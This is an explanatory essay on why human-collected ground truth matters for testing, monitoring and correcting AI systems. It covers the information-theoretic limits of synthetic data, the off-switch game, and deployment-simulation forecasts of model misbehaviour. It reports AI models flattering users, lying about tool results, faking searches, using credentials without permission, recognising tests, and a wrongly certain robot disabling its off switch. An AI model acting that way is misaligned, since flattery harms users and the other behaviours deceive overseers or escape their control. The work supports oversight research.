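# Human-collected ground truth in AI oversight: what depends on it and whether synthetic data can replace it

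## What is ground truth, and how can a person be a sensor for it?

Ground truth is the set of facts, or the best available record of them, against which people check a model's output. The ground truth for a program that identifies crops in satellite images is what the farmers planted. The ground truth for a chatbot that answers medical questions is what later turned out to be wrong with the patient. Some of these facts are in machine-readable databases. Others are known only because a person went and looked, answered a question, made a judgment or did something that left a record, and much of this information never goes online. The people who test and supervise AI systems depend on such data. Language models can now write plausible labels, survey answers and even the user's half of a conversation, so it is tempting to generate the data instead of collecting them.

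### From aerial photographs to machine learning

The term "ground truth" came into technical use through aerial reconnaissance. *On ‘ground’ truth and why we should abandon the term* (Woodhouse, 2021) cites CIA documents from early 1964 that use it. One of them describes ground truth as "complete, accurate, and fully documented data on the actual target conditions". These data included hourly weather reports for the day before the flight, flash photographs of the targets and airport logs. An aircraft recorded an area, and an analyst decided what the image showed. Somebody at the site wrote down what was there, and the analyst compared that record with their reading of the image.

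Civilian scientists soon used the same procedure to map crops. Woodhouse conjectures that the term carried over easily to crop mapping because "is this field wheat?", like "is that a tank?", is a yes-or-no question. A person standing nearby is the best available judge of either. He accepts the term for cases like these, but almost everywhere else he prefers the language of measurement theory, in which a scientist compares a new method with an "accepted reference value", usually one from a method with much less uncertainty.

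His example from Greenland shows why the wording matters. Weather stations there measure albedo, the share of sunlight that a surface reflects, over a patch of at most 346 square metres. One pixel of the satellite product covers about 214,000 square metres. Researchers flew a drone over the area to link the two scales and found that the stations overstated the albedo of the wider area by up to 10%. The stations measured their own patches of snow accurately, but scientists tended to blame the satellite for any mismatch because they thought of the station readings as ground truth.

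Ground truth has taken on a narrower meaning in machine learning. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, defines it as the labels, assumed to be correct, that developers use to train and evaluate models. A label is the answer attached to one item, such as "malignant" for a scan or "aggressive" for a social media post. A model's accuracy is the share of items on which its output matches the label.

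A proxy is a quantity measured in place of one that is too costly or impossible to measure directly. For example, a researcher might use brain activity as a proxy for pain. Field data are measurements people make where the events happen, as opposed to text already online. Synthetic data come from a model and replace or supplement measurements of the world. Researchers can know some properties of synthetic data exactly. For instance, they have inserted artificial nodules into real lung scans to test how well people and programs detect them. Because they placed the nodules themselves, they know exactly where each one is, but they cannot learn from those scans alone whether real tumours look like the inserted ones.

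### Four kinds of human measurement

Writing about mapmaking, the geographer Goodchild (2007) described humanity in *Citizens as Voluntary Sensors* as a collection of six billion "intelligent, mobile sensors". Sagl and Resch (2015), in *Mobile Phones as Ubiquitous Social and Environmental Geo-Sensors*, quote a broader definition, under which people also contribute their sensations and perceptions as "measurements". A human measurement, in the broad sense, is any datum obtained from a person, and there are four kinds.

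The simplest way for a person to act as a sensor is to observe the physical world, as when a surveyor looks at a field and records that the crop is barley. A camera could often record the same thing if someone had already installed it in the right place, and a gauge measures a river's level better than any passer-by. Instruments do worse with facts that depend on what people know or agree on. Goodchild's examples are the names residents give to places and how they use land and buildings, which no aerial image shows.

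People also report their own states and opinions, as when a patient rates her pain from nought to ten. Pauen (2023), in *Mental measurement and the introspective privilege*, discusses a proxy for such ratings, the Neurologic Pain Signature, an algorithm that reads brain scans and distinguishes up to six degrees of pain caused by heat. Its makers needed people's reports of pain to establish and calibrate it. Pauen argues that such a device can still sometimes overrule a report, though some philosophers conclude that it never can. His best case is Anton's syndrome, in which patients with severe damage to the visual cortex insist that they can see. They fail simple tests of sight, such as noticing which hand the doctor holds out, and the best explanation of all the evidence is that they are blind. The evidence can also support a patient's report. Badly wounded people under stress sometimes deny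 feeling pain, and they are probably right, because the spinal cord can block the signal.

Pauen compares this with the history of the thermometer, which began from people's sense of hot and cold and became far more precise than that sense. He still expects people's reports to remain indispensable for capturing the breadth of their experience. Opinions seem even harder to measure with an instrument, since no scanner shows which of two tax proposals a person would rather live under.

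Judging an output is the kind of measurement most particular to AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a contractor reads two answers from a chatbot and marks the better one, and the developer trains the model on thousands of such choices. A camera can't do this, but another test might, depending on the judgement. When a radiologist calls a shadow on a scan malignant, she is estimating a fact that a biopsy could settle. No comparable test exists when a reader calls an answer helpful to him, and the nearest thing to a check is to ask him again or see what he does next.

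Last, a person can be a sensor by doing something that leaves a record. Goodchild mentions a company that tracked some 500,000 vehicles on American highways to produce live data on congestion. The company recorded the drivers' behaviour with instruments and didn't ask them anything. A fleet of self-driving cars would fill the same database, but the data would describe how self-driving cars behave, not how people drive. The equivalent for a chatbot is production data, the records of real users' interactions with a deployed system.

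### Where ground truth enters oversight

People who oversee an AI system test it before release, monitor it afterwards and correct it when it goes wrong. Each step needs ground truth in a different form.

To test an AI system, an evaluator prepares inputs with known answers, runs the system on them and counts how many outputs match. The known answers are ground truth, and so is knowledge of how people will use the system, because without it the evaluator cannot tell whether the test inputs resemble real ones. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, call such tests valuable but limited. Most take place in controlled settings that leave out the variety of real interactions, and the same input may produce different outputs on different runs. Some models have also detected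 that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use.

Monitoring starts once the system is at least partly in operation, and Rao and colleagues count any type of measurement as monitoring. Live cases arrive without known correct answers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes how air traffic controllers deal with this. They compare the AI system's conflict alerts and trajectory predictions with sources that do not pass through it, such as flight strips (the slips that record each flight's details) and alerts from ground staff. When these disagree, the controller knows that something is wrong, but may have to look again to find out which source has erred.

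Most settings have fewer independent sources. Mondaq's *Monitoring AI Systems in Production*, which summarises the same institute's findings, reports that reliable ground-truth data are often unavailable at scale in live operation. This shortage matters legally in Europe because the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data after deployment.

Correcting an error takes more information than detecting it. A complaint can show that an output was wrong without showing what the right output would have been, which a developer needs to retrain the system. The developer also needs cases that were not in the training data to test whether the correction worked. Rao and colleagues describe this as a loop in which signals from real use inform the next round of safeguards and the next tests before release.

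### Authority and sensing

A person can take part in this loop without having any control over it. Umang Bhatt, who works on trustworthy AI at the University of Cambridge, illustrates this with two clinicians in his March 2026 essay for Noema magazine, *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World*. One clinician exercises authority by signing off a treatment plan. When the system prompts the other, she only checks whether the patient has a fever, doing the work of a thermometer. The essay is about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks through software on their own and have begun to hire people to look at things for them. Bhatt fears a world in which people are "less in the loop and more on call".

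A person is giving readings, in Bhatt's sense, when someone else chooses the question and decides what follows from the answer. This has little to do with skill, and the same doctor may both give readings and make those decisions within an hour. The distinction also doesn't correspond to the four kinds of measurement. A contractor who ranks chatbot answers exercises judgement all day, but she is still giving readings because she has no say in what the developer does with the rankings.

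Oversight needs more than the first clinician. If she has seen only the agent's summary of the case, she can refuse the plan but has no grounds for doing so. Bhatt warns that a content moderator with too many flagged posts may default to "approve", and that a stream of small confirmations wears down professional judgement. Munir and colleagues report that in data annotation, where it is increasingly usual for a model to propose a label and a person to verify it, the proposal anchors the person's view. A temperature that a nurse took before anybody mentioned the agent's diagnosis may be a better check on that diagnosis than a specialist's approval, as long as the reading reaches somebody who can act on it.

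Some roles give a person little authority and involve little sensing. Bhatt points to agents that choose a purchase or rank job applicants and then ask a person to confirm. The person bears the consequences of a choice the agent has in effect already made, and their confirmation is poor evidence that the choice was right.

### Every ground truth is constructed

In *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*, Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue that people construct ground truth rather than simply collect it. Somebody has to decide where, when and whom to observe, which features to record, what the categories are and who assigns them. Different decisions would have produced a different ground truth for the same task.

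Investigators trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, and it reached 74% accuracy. A new model, trained after they regrouped the same pixels into 5 coarser types, reached 92%. Which figure is the right one depends on whether the people choosing a rover's landing site need all 14 distinctions. A widely used mushroom data set puts every species of unknown edibility in the poisonous class. This is sensible advice for anyone planning to eat one, but the data set doesn't show which species those were, so a model's score partly reflects how well it matches these cautious labels.

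A model's accuracy figure therefore holds only for one reference and one purpose. Högberg and colleagues call this "situated reliability" and recommend building several ground truths for the same problem and comparing the results. Some answers are still better than others. The two Mars maps can both be correct about the same rocks because people chose a different level of detail for each, but whether either map is correct still depends on the rocks.

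The argument is strongest for judgements. Munir and colleagues cite a study of posts by vulnerable people in Chicago, in which community members marked more posts as aggressive than student annotators did. Both groups answered the same question about the same words, and nobody can visit a site to find out who was right. A developer who settles such disagreements by majority vote is deciding whose reading counts. The researchers who used about 40 contractors to align a version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, conceded that the group did not represent everyone the model would affect.

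A reference can also be wrong, which is a different problem from being constructed, and the effects of its errors can be calculated. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 conversations with a chatbot contain a certain failure. An automatic detector catches 85% of the failures and wrongly flags 15% of the other conversations. Human reviewers, who are right 95% of the time, supply the labels. They mark 95 conversations that contain the failure and 495 conversations without it, for a total of 590. If the detector's errors are unrelated to the reviewers', it flags about 155 of those 590, so it appears to catch 26% of failures instead of 85%. In simulations reported in *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* (Foody, 2024), the apparent detection rate fell as low as 15% for very rare classes, even with a highly accurate reference. Researchers can estimate the reference's error rates and correct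 for them, which is fairly easy when the errors are independent.

Errors shared by the classifier and the reference have the opposite effect, making the classifier look better than it is. In one of Foody's scenarios, a classifier that found 85% of the true cases appeared to find nearly 89%, because the reference missed some of the same cases. Foody expects this wherever similar processes produce the output and the labels. A language model writing the answer key for another language model is a close match.

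## Why can a model not supply missing observations itself?

A language model that writes the answer key for another model may share that model's mistakes. Even if it doesn't, its output depends on its training data and on chance, so the output cannot contain more information about the world than those data did. Information theory makes this claim precise and shows when it does not apply.

### The data processing inequality

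Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces a person's uncertainty about another, on average. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If W is a fact about the world and D is a set of data, then

I(W;D) = H(W) − H(W|D)

where H(W) is the uncertainty about W at the start and H(W|D) is the average uncertainty left after seeing D. For a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability p, the uncertainty is −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂ (1−p). That is 1 bit when p is 0.5, and it shrinks to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1.

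Now suppose that the world W shapes the data D, a developer trains a model on D, and the model produces output S. The data processing inequality is

I(W;S) ≤ I(W;D).

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply it to synthetic data and give a short proof. There are two ways to split up the information that D and S jointly hold about W:

I(W;D) + I(W;S|D) = I(W;S) + I(W;D|S)

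The term I(W;S|D) is the information about the world W that the output S adds for somebody who already has the data D. It equals zero because the world influenced the output only through the data. So I(W;S) equals I(W;D) minus I(W;D|S). Since I(W;D|S) is never negative, I(W;S) can't exceed I(W;D). Random sampling makes the output more varied, but it adds no information about W because the random numbers have no connection with W.

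### Ten thousand reports and one visit

Suppose a charity needs to know whether the water pump in a village works. Half of all such pumps work. Predictions based on the charity's files, which record the pump's age and past repairs, are correct 80% of the time, both for pumps that work and for pumps that don't. The files reduce the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, so they provide 0.28 bits of information about whether the pump works.

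The files suggest that this pump works. A model trained on them writes ten thousand reports in the style of villagers, and about 8,000 describe a working pump. From these the charity learns, to within a percentage point, that the model puts the chance of a working pump at 80%, but the files already contained that information. A single generated report would be right only 68% of the time and would carry about 0.10 bits of information about whether the pump works. As the model writes more reports, the total approaches but never exceeds 0.28 bits.

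Someone then visits the village and tries the pump handle. If her report is right 95% of the time, it provides 0.71 bits of information about whether the pump works. Some of that information is already in the files. If her errors are independent of errors in the files, the two sources together provide 0.77 bits, so her visit adds 0.49 bits to what the files provide. If she reports that the pump is broken, the chance that it works drops from 80% to 17%, which reverses the prediction.

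The generated reports do real damage when an analyst counts them as if ten thousand people had made the trip. A margin of 8,000 to 2,000 would seem to leave no room for doubt, yet one pump in five with files like these is broken. *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026) rejects this way of enlarging a sample for statistical inference. (Using model predictions to get more out of a smaller number of real visits is a different and sounder idea.)

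D must cover everything that went into the model, including its prompt, and a large language model was trained on far more than one charity's files. It may have learned that pumps of this make tend to fail after eight years, in which case its output would give the charity new information. On Li and colleagues' criterion, synthetic data can improve a model when an outside signal carries information about the task beyond what the training data hold. A fixed teacher model counts as such a signal, as does a verifier that filters the output. But if nobody has recorded whether this pump is working this week, the teacher model doesn't have that fact either.

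Li and colleagues trained a model to judge whether chatbot replies met the user's requirements, such as being concise. They gave it no list of requirements, so it had to infer them from the conversation. They then retrained it repeatedly on its own earlier judgements, with no outside signal. The replies under test stayed the same, but the judge accepted a smaller share of them each round until it rejected nearly everything. Comparing its judgements with a fixed set of human verdicts on the same replies would have exposed the drift, but reading its criticisms would not have, because they looked reasonable in each round.

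### Facts that follow from existing knowledge

None of this is an obstacle when the answer follows from what people already have. In September 2026, an internal Anthropic model produced a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to *FLT* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. Lean is a language in which a computer checks that each step of a proof follows from the axioms or earlier steps. The model worked from a 1995 exposition of the argument by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor. The proof required no new observations, and its validity doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

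No observation was missing in the sense the inequality uses. The theorem follows from the axioms, so an observer with unlimited computing power had no uncertainty to remove. Real observers have limited computing power, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. Standard information theory ignores this limit, so it explains little about AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at board games using only the rules and no human games. The rules determined every good move in principle, but finding those moves took an enormous amount of computation.

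Finzi and colleagues therefore propose a different quantity, epiplexity, which measures how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Computation can increase epiplexity even when mutual information with the outside world stays the same. They illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules update a grid of cells. An observer with unlimited computing power could simulate the grid, but a limited one does better by learning which shapes recur and how they move, even though the rules don't specify those shapes. Epiplexity does not measure whether the structure is useful for any particular task, so a model could learn a great deal from a data set without learning anything about the pump.

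The same reasoning applies to records that people have collected but not fully analysed. Suppose the charity's files also contain years of mobile payments for water, and a better model uses them to predict the pump's condition with 90% accuracy. Its predictions provide 0.53 bits of information about the pump's condition, compared with 0.28 from the old analysis. The inequality still holds, because the files contained at least 0.53 bits all along. To the charity, the model appears to have created the extra information, and a model that relied on a spurious pattern in the payments would look similar at first. The charity can tell the difference by checking the predictions against pumps whose condition somebody has recorded.

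When a computer accepts a Lean proof, the proof establishes the statement in the code, which may differ from the statement in the accompanying paper. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a later post on Xena, discusses the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. According to a passage from the post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mastodon, 290 theorems came with Lean code, and in around 38 of those cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not checked the main result. OpenAI had never said that the code covered more. Lean is very reliable for checking whether a proof works, but somebody still has to compare the formal statement with the question that mathematicians were asking.

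### Proposing and measuring

People cannot work out from axioms whether a protein sticks to its target, so a person or a machine has to measure it. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, where it proposed experiments, received the results and decided what to try next. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports a 40% reduction in the cost of producing a protein. It also contrasts biology with mathematics and physics, where researchers can often evaluate an idea without a physical experiment.

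The model designed 480 plates of experiments, and only two had fundamental flaws, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*. A unit conversion error left one of them with only glucose and ribose, and it made no protein. A language model asked to imagine the results could have given a plausible yield for that plate. All the results concern a single protein in a single production system, so finding out how well the recipe works for others takes more experiments.

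The two jobs are more clearly separate in OpenAI's protein-design work of November 2026. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes small proteins that a general-purpose model designed to bind to given targets. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) that GPT-6.2 proposed shapes for proteins to bind five targets, and that specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. It also reports that the laboratory tested 322 designs and detected binding in 35 of them (10.9%), with at least one success for every target.

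This is a remarkable result for a model that was not built for biology, although the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported 19%. But the 322 proposals would have been worthless as measurements. All of them had passed the screening, and the laboratory found no binding in 287. A design with an 11% chance of success carries about 0.50 bits of uncertainty, which a perfect test would remove entirely but generating more designs would not reduce.

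Success rates were much higher when the model redesigned parts of existing antibodies and nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Of 182 redesigned nanobody sequences, 128 bound their targets, and 179 of 272 redesigned antibody fragments still bound theirs. OpenAI also scored designs by computer on the MotifBench benchmark. Its newest internal model met the requirements 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. That score is a proxy for laboratory performance, and according to 凤凰网, experiments have not yet confirmed it.

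Better proposals reduce the number of measurements a project needs. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) states that deep-learning methods can now find binders for many targets from only tens of designs. The paper examines how much of the remaining expertise and labour an AI agent could supply if given written instructions for a whole design campaign. An agent could plausibly take over nearly all of that work, and robots could run the tests, but the project would still depend on physically testing whether the proteins bind their targets.

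### Preferences as the thing to measure

Some of the most important facts in AI oversight are about what people want. No instrument measures whether a person would welcome an action an AI system is about to take. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the person's decision to allow or stop the action as an observation, and shows when an AI system gains by waiting for that decision.

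The game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot can take an action worth U to the human, where U may be negative. It has three options: act without asking her, which yields U; switch itself off, which yields 0; or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to let it proceed or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for her, but it has only a probability distribution over U. She can't write down her preferences in full, but she can tell whether she wants this action.

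If she decides rationally, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting then yields U or 0, whichever is larger, and its average value is E[max(U,0)]. Without her the robot has to rely on its average estimate. It acts if E[U] is positive and switches itself off if not, which yields max(E[U],0). The gain from deferring to her is therefore

E[max(U,0)] − max(E[U],0).

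The robot's expected gain from deferring to the human is never negative, because max(U,0) is always at least as large as both U and 0. The gain is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might help but might also do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to a standard theorem in decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected payoff of someone who uses it rationally. Here the information is the human's choice, from which the robot learns whether U is above or below zero.

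The size of the gain depends on how uncertain the robot is. Suppose its belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then E[max(U,0)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution and φ its density. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the robot expects the action to help but assigns a 31% chance to harm, and deferring gains it about 0.40. With the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.5, the chance of harm is about 2% and the gain is 0.004.

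The robot might instead consult a simulation of the human, trained on records of her past choices. If the robot's belief about U already takes full account of those records, the simulated answer cannot change that belief, so the robot gains nothing by asking. The simulation could still help a robot that had not learned everything it could from the records, but it would not reveal a preference she had never expressed.

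People make mistakes, and a mistaken answer can be worse than none. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. In a simpler model than theirs, the human makes the wrong choice with a fixed probability, whatever the stakes. The robot with a standard deviation of 2 then still gains by deferring as long as the human errs less than about 22% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the limit is about 0.4%, and hardly any human supervisor is that reliable.

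In the model that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse, people err mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U, the value of its action to the human, is normal with mean μ and variance σ², they find that the robot's gain from deferring to her equals σ² times the average rate at which her chance of approving rises with U, minus |μ| times the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. If her choices don't depend on U, that rate is zero, and her use of the off switch gives the robot no information about U. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that the original assumptions are usually unrealistic, extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

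A robot that is wrongly certain is more dangerous than one with an unreliable supervisor. For example, an action's value might vary with a standard deviation of 2, while the robot believes the figure is 0.5 and expects its supervisor to err 1% of the time. The robot calculates that deferring to her would lose slightly more than it gains, so it acts without asking her. Deferring would actually have gained 0.38, because nearly a third of such actions do harm and she would have stopped almost all of those. A robot with no doubt about an action's value expects no benefit from asking even a perfect human, and it will disable its off switch if it expects its supervisor to make any mistakes.

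Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that excess uncertainty reduces this value more when the robot has many actions to choose from. To calibrate the robot's uncertainty, designers need evidence of how often people actually object to what such systems do.

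The game also assumes that the human knows U when she decides. In practice she may have seen only a summary that the robot wrote. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies players with incomplete information. The robot may also lack information that she has. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even if it knew her preferences exactly, it might be missing a fact about the world and choose an action she knows to be disastrous. They also acknowledge that in their model her decision is the only source of information about U. If there were others, the robot might do better to disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself whether to go ahead.

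## Why do alignment evaluations need records of real use?

Developers usually look to alignment evaluations for evidence of how often an AI system does things people object to. These evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend, for instance whether it admits that it could not finish a task. Evaluators write the prompts themselves, generate them with a model, or pick real prompts that caused trouble before. Such prompts are useful for learning how a model behaves under pressure, but they give a poor estimate of how often it will misbehave in ordinary use.

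*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) identifies three weaknesses in alignment evaluations that use prompts written by evaluators. Evaluators write prompts only for failures they have thought of, so coverage is narrow. They choose prompts to provoke failures, so the prompts are not representative of real use. Models also often recognise that they are being tested, which may change their behaviour.

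The second weakness can be very large. GPT-5.1 produced harassing content in 29.4% of its replies to one set of difficult prompts, but in only 0.07% of its replies to real users. OpenAI never meant the first figure to estimate the second, but developers use such scores to judge whether a new model is better or worse than the last one, and the scores can be misleading there too. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the share of difficult prompts on which the model helped with violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real use fell by 44%.

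Tests in which a language model plays the user can also give different results from real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update to that model's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release), reports on simulated conversations about self-harm. In these, 90.1% of replies were safe, down from 96.7% for the previous model. Online experiments with real users showed no increase in undesirable replies, and OpenAI said it would investigate the difference.

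### The sycophantic update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a failure that none of the company's tests caught. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI had three kinds of evidence before the launch. Its offline evaluations, which run the model on prepared prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on launches tracked sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, which compares versions by thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the small number of users who were given the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did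 not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style.

OpenAI sided with the users and launched the model. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was misbehaving. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The offline tests failed because of gaps in their coverage, but the A/B test gave a misleading result even though it used real people. A thumbs-up records that someone liked a reply, which is only a proxy for whether the reply helped them. Flattery makes people like a reply more without helping them more. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the model's training as a reward, so the A/B test was partly measuring something the training had increased. The best evidence came from a few experts who noticed a problem but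 couldn't quantify it.

OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking a launch based on qualitative evidence, even when the A/B results look good. It could have learned more by reading the conversations for signs of sycophancy than from the ratings attached to them.

### Models that recognise a test

To measure this recognition, known as evaluation awareness, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. The model labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of those from real use. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real-use transcripts it mislabelled came from users who were testing the model's abilities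 or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so the researchers also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it replies. GPT-5.2 wrote that it was in an alignment test in 26.8% of samples from tests for scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims) and in 0.018% of real conversations. Reasoning about grading or oversight more generally, which researchers call metagaming, appeared in 62% of the scheming samples and 0.12% of the real conversations.

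When a model detects that it is being tested, it can look better or worse than it is in real use. It may behave well because it predicts that somebody will check its actions, or carelessly because it treats the situation as fake.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues address all three weaknesses with a method they call deployment simulation, which reuses the openings of real conversations. Suppose GPT-5.2 is in use and OpenAI wants to know how GPT-5.4 will behave.

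1. **Sample.** The researchers remove identifying details from recent GPT-5.2 conversations and draw user messages from them at random. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete everything after it.
2. **Regenerate.** GPT-5.4 writes the next reply.
3. **Audit.** An automated system searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
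4. **Forecast.** The researchers write a fixed grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, and a grader model applies it to every reply. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. **Check.** After the release, the same grader goes through real GPT-5.4 conversations, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The user's messages in these conversations come from real use. The model generates the reply, but the reply is what is being tested, so it doesn't replace anything a person would have supplied. The simulation stops after one reply. Continuing would require a simulated user message, because no real user has ever answered that reply. In early experiments, simulating further turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

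The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4 it tracked 20 categories, of which eleven were types of harmful content, such as harassment and extremism, and nine were mostly kinds of deception or evasion, such as lying about a tool's results. The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and excluded business accounts, outside developers' applications, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The forecasts therefore describe a large part of ChatGPT use but leave out people who guard their privacy.

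Williams and colleagues publicly registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered their final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The first comparison is between deployment simulation and OpenAI's difficult prompts, which cover only harmful content. Over three releases, 13 rates of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the difficult prompts predicted 7 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed any prompt, so the scores were identical and predicted no direction. The gap is smaller across all 27 changes, of which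 deployment simulation predicted 20 and the difficult prompts predicted 16.

Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of category and release. A high correlation is easy to get here because the categories differ so much in frequency. GPT-5.4's actual rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies, so any forecaster who knows that fabricated facts are far more common than extremist content will score well. On the published GPT-5.4 figures alone, the forecasts correlate with the outcomes at about 0.88, while copying GPT-5.2's rates gives about 0.87.

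The simulation was more accurate than copying the old rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was not significantly better (p = 0.66). Williams and colleagues explain that many rates barely changed between the two models, and that the simulation has a fixed bias that matters most when little changes. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate in 8. This comparison favors the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least that factor. Nobody knows in advance which categories will change, either. Still, these are the changes a developer most needs to know about before a release.

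The method did best at forecasting lies about tools and worst at forecasting calculator hacking. GPT-5.2 had lied about tools 65 times per 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast 198 for GPT-5.4, and the actual figure was 207. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11, so assuming no change would have been closer, off by a factor of about three.

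To find the source of such errors, the researchers also simulated GPT-5.4 from its own conversations, so that any remaining gap between simulation and reality had to come from the simulated environment, not from changes in what people asked. The environment caused most of the largest errors, and without its effect the worst miss would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect that they had run the model through different software from the version that serves users, and they have since corrected this. This is encouraging because fixing software is easier than predicting what people will ask next year.

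A retrospective run on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations showed that the audit would have found calculator hacking before release. This behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in ChatGPT over the period. But it is a single, fairly common behaviour, so the result doesn't show how well the audit would find rarer ones.

Tests built on past conversations can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the practical limit in these experiments at one in 200,000 messages and recommends adversarial testing for anything rarer. Past conversations also cannot show how people will use an ability that no earlier model had.

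The last step has a less visible limit, because the same grader produces both the forecast and the actual rate. If the grader misses a certain kind of deception, the two can agree and both be wrong, just as a classifier can agree with a reference that shares its errors. Only a separate check of the grader, for example against human labels, would reveal the error.

OpenAI began publishing these forecasts before the method was settled. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) calls the procedure "still experimental" and acknowledges that the estimates are sometimes significantly biased. Two months later, the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) did not compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened because, it explained, the simulation had changed too much for the comparison to be fair. OpenAI promised to make such checks a priority.

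### Coding agents

Simulating a chatbot is fairly easy because its reply is mostly text. A coding agent is harder to simulate because it reads files, runs commands and contacts other services, sometimes hundreds of times in one task. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the response to each command. When the simulator had no further help, a judge model choosing between a real and a simulated continuation of the same task mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge could not tell the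 two apart. The improvement came largely from giving the simulator more records of what had happened.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) applies the method to 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor found serious misbehaviour, such as using credentials without permission, in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's continuations and 73 of those by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original records, which came from a mixture of models.

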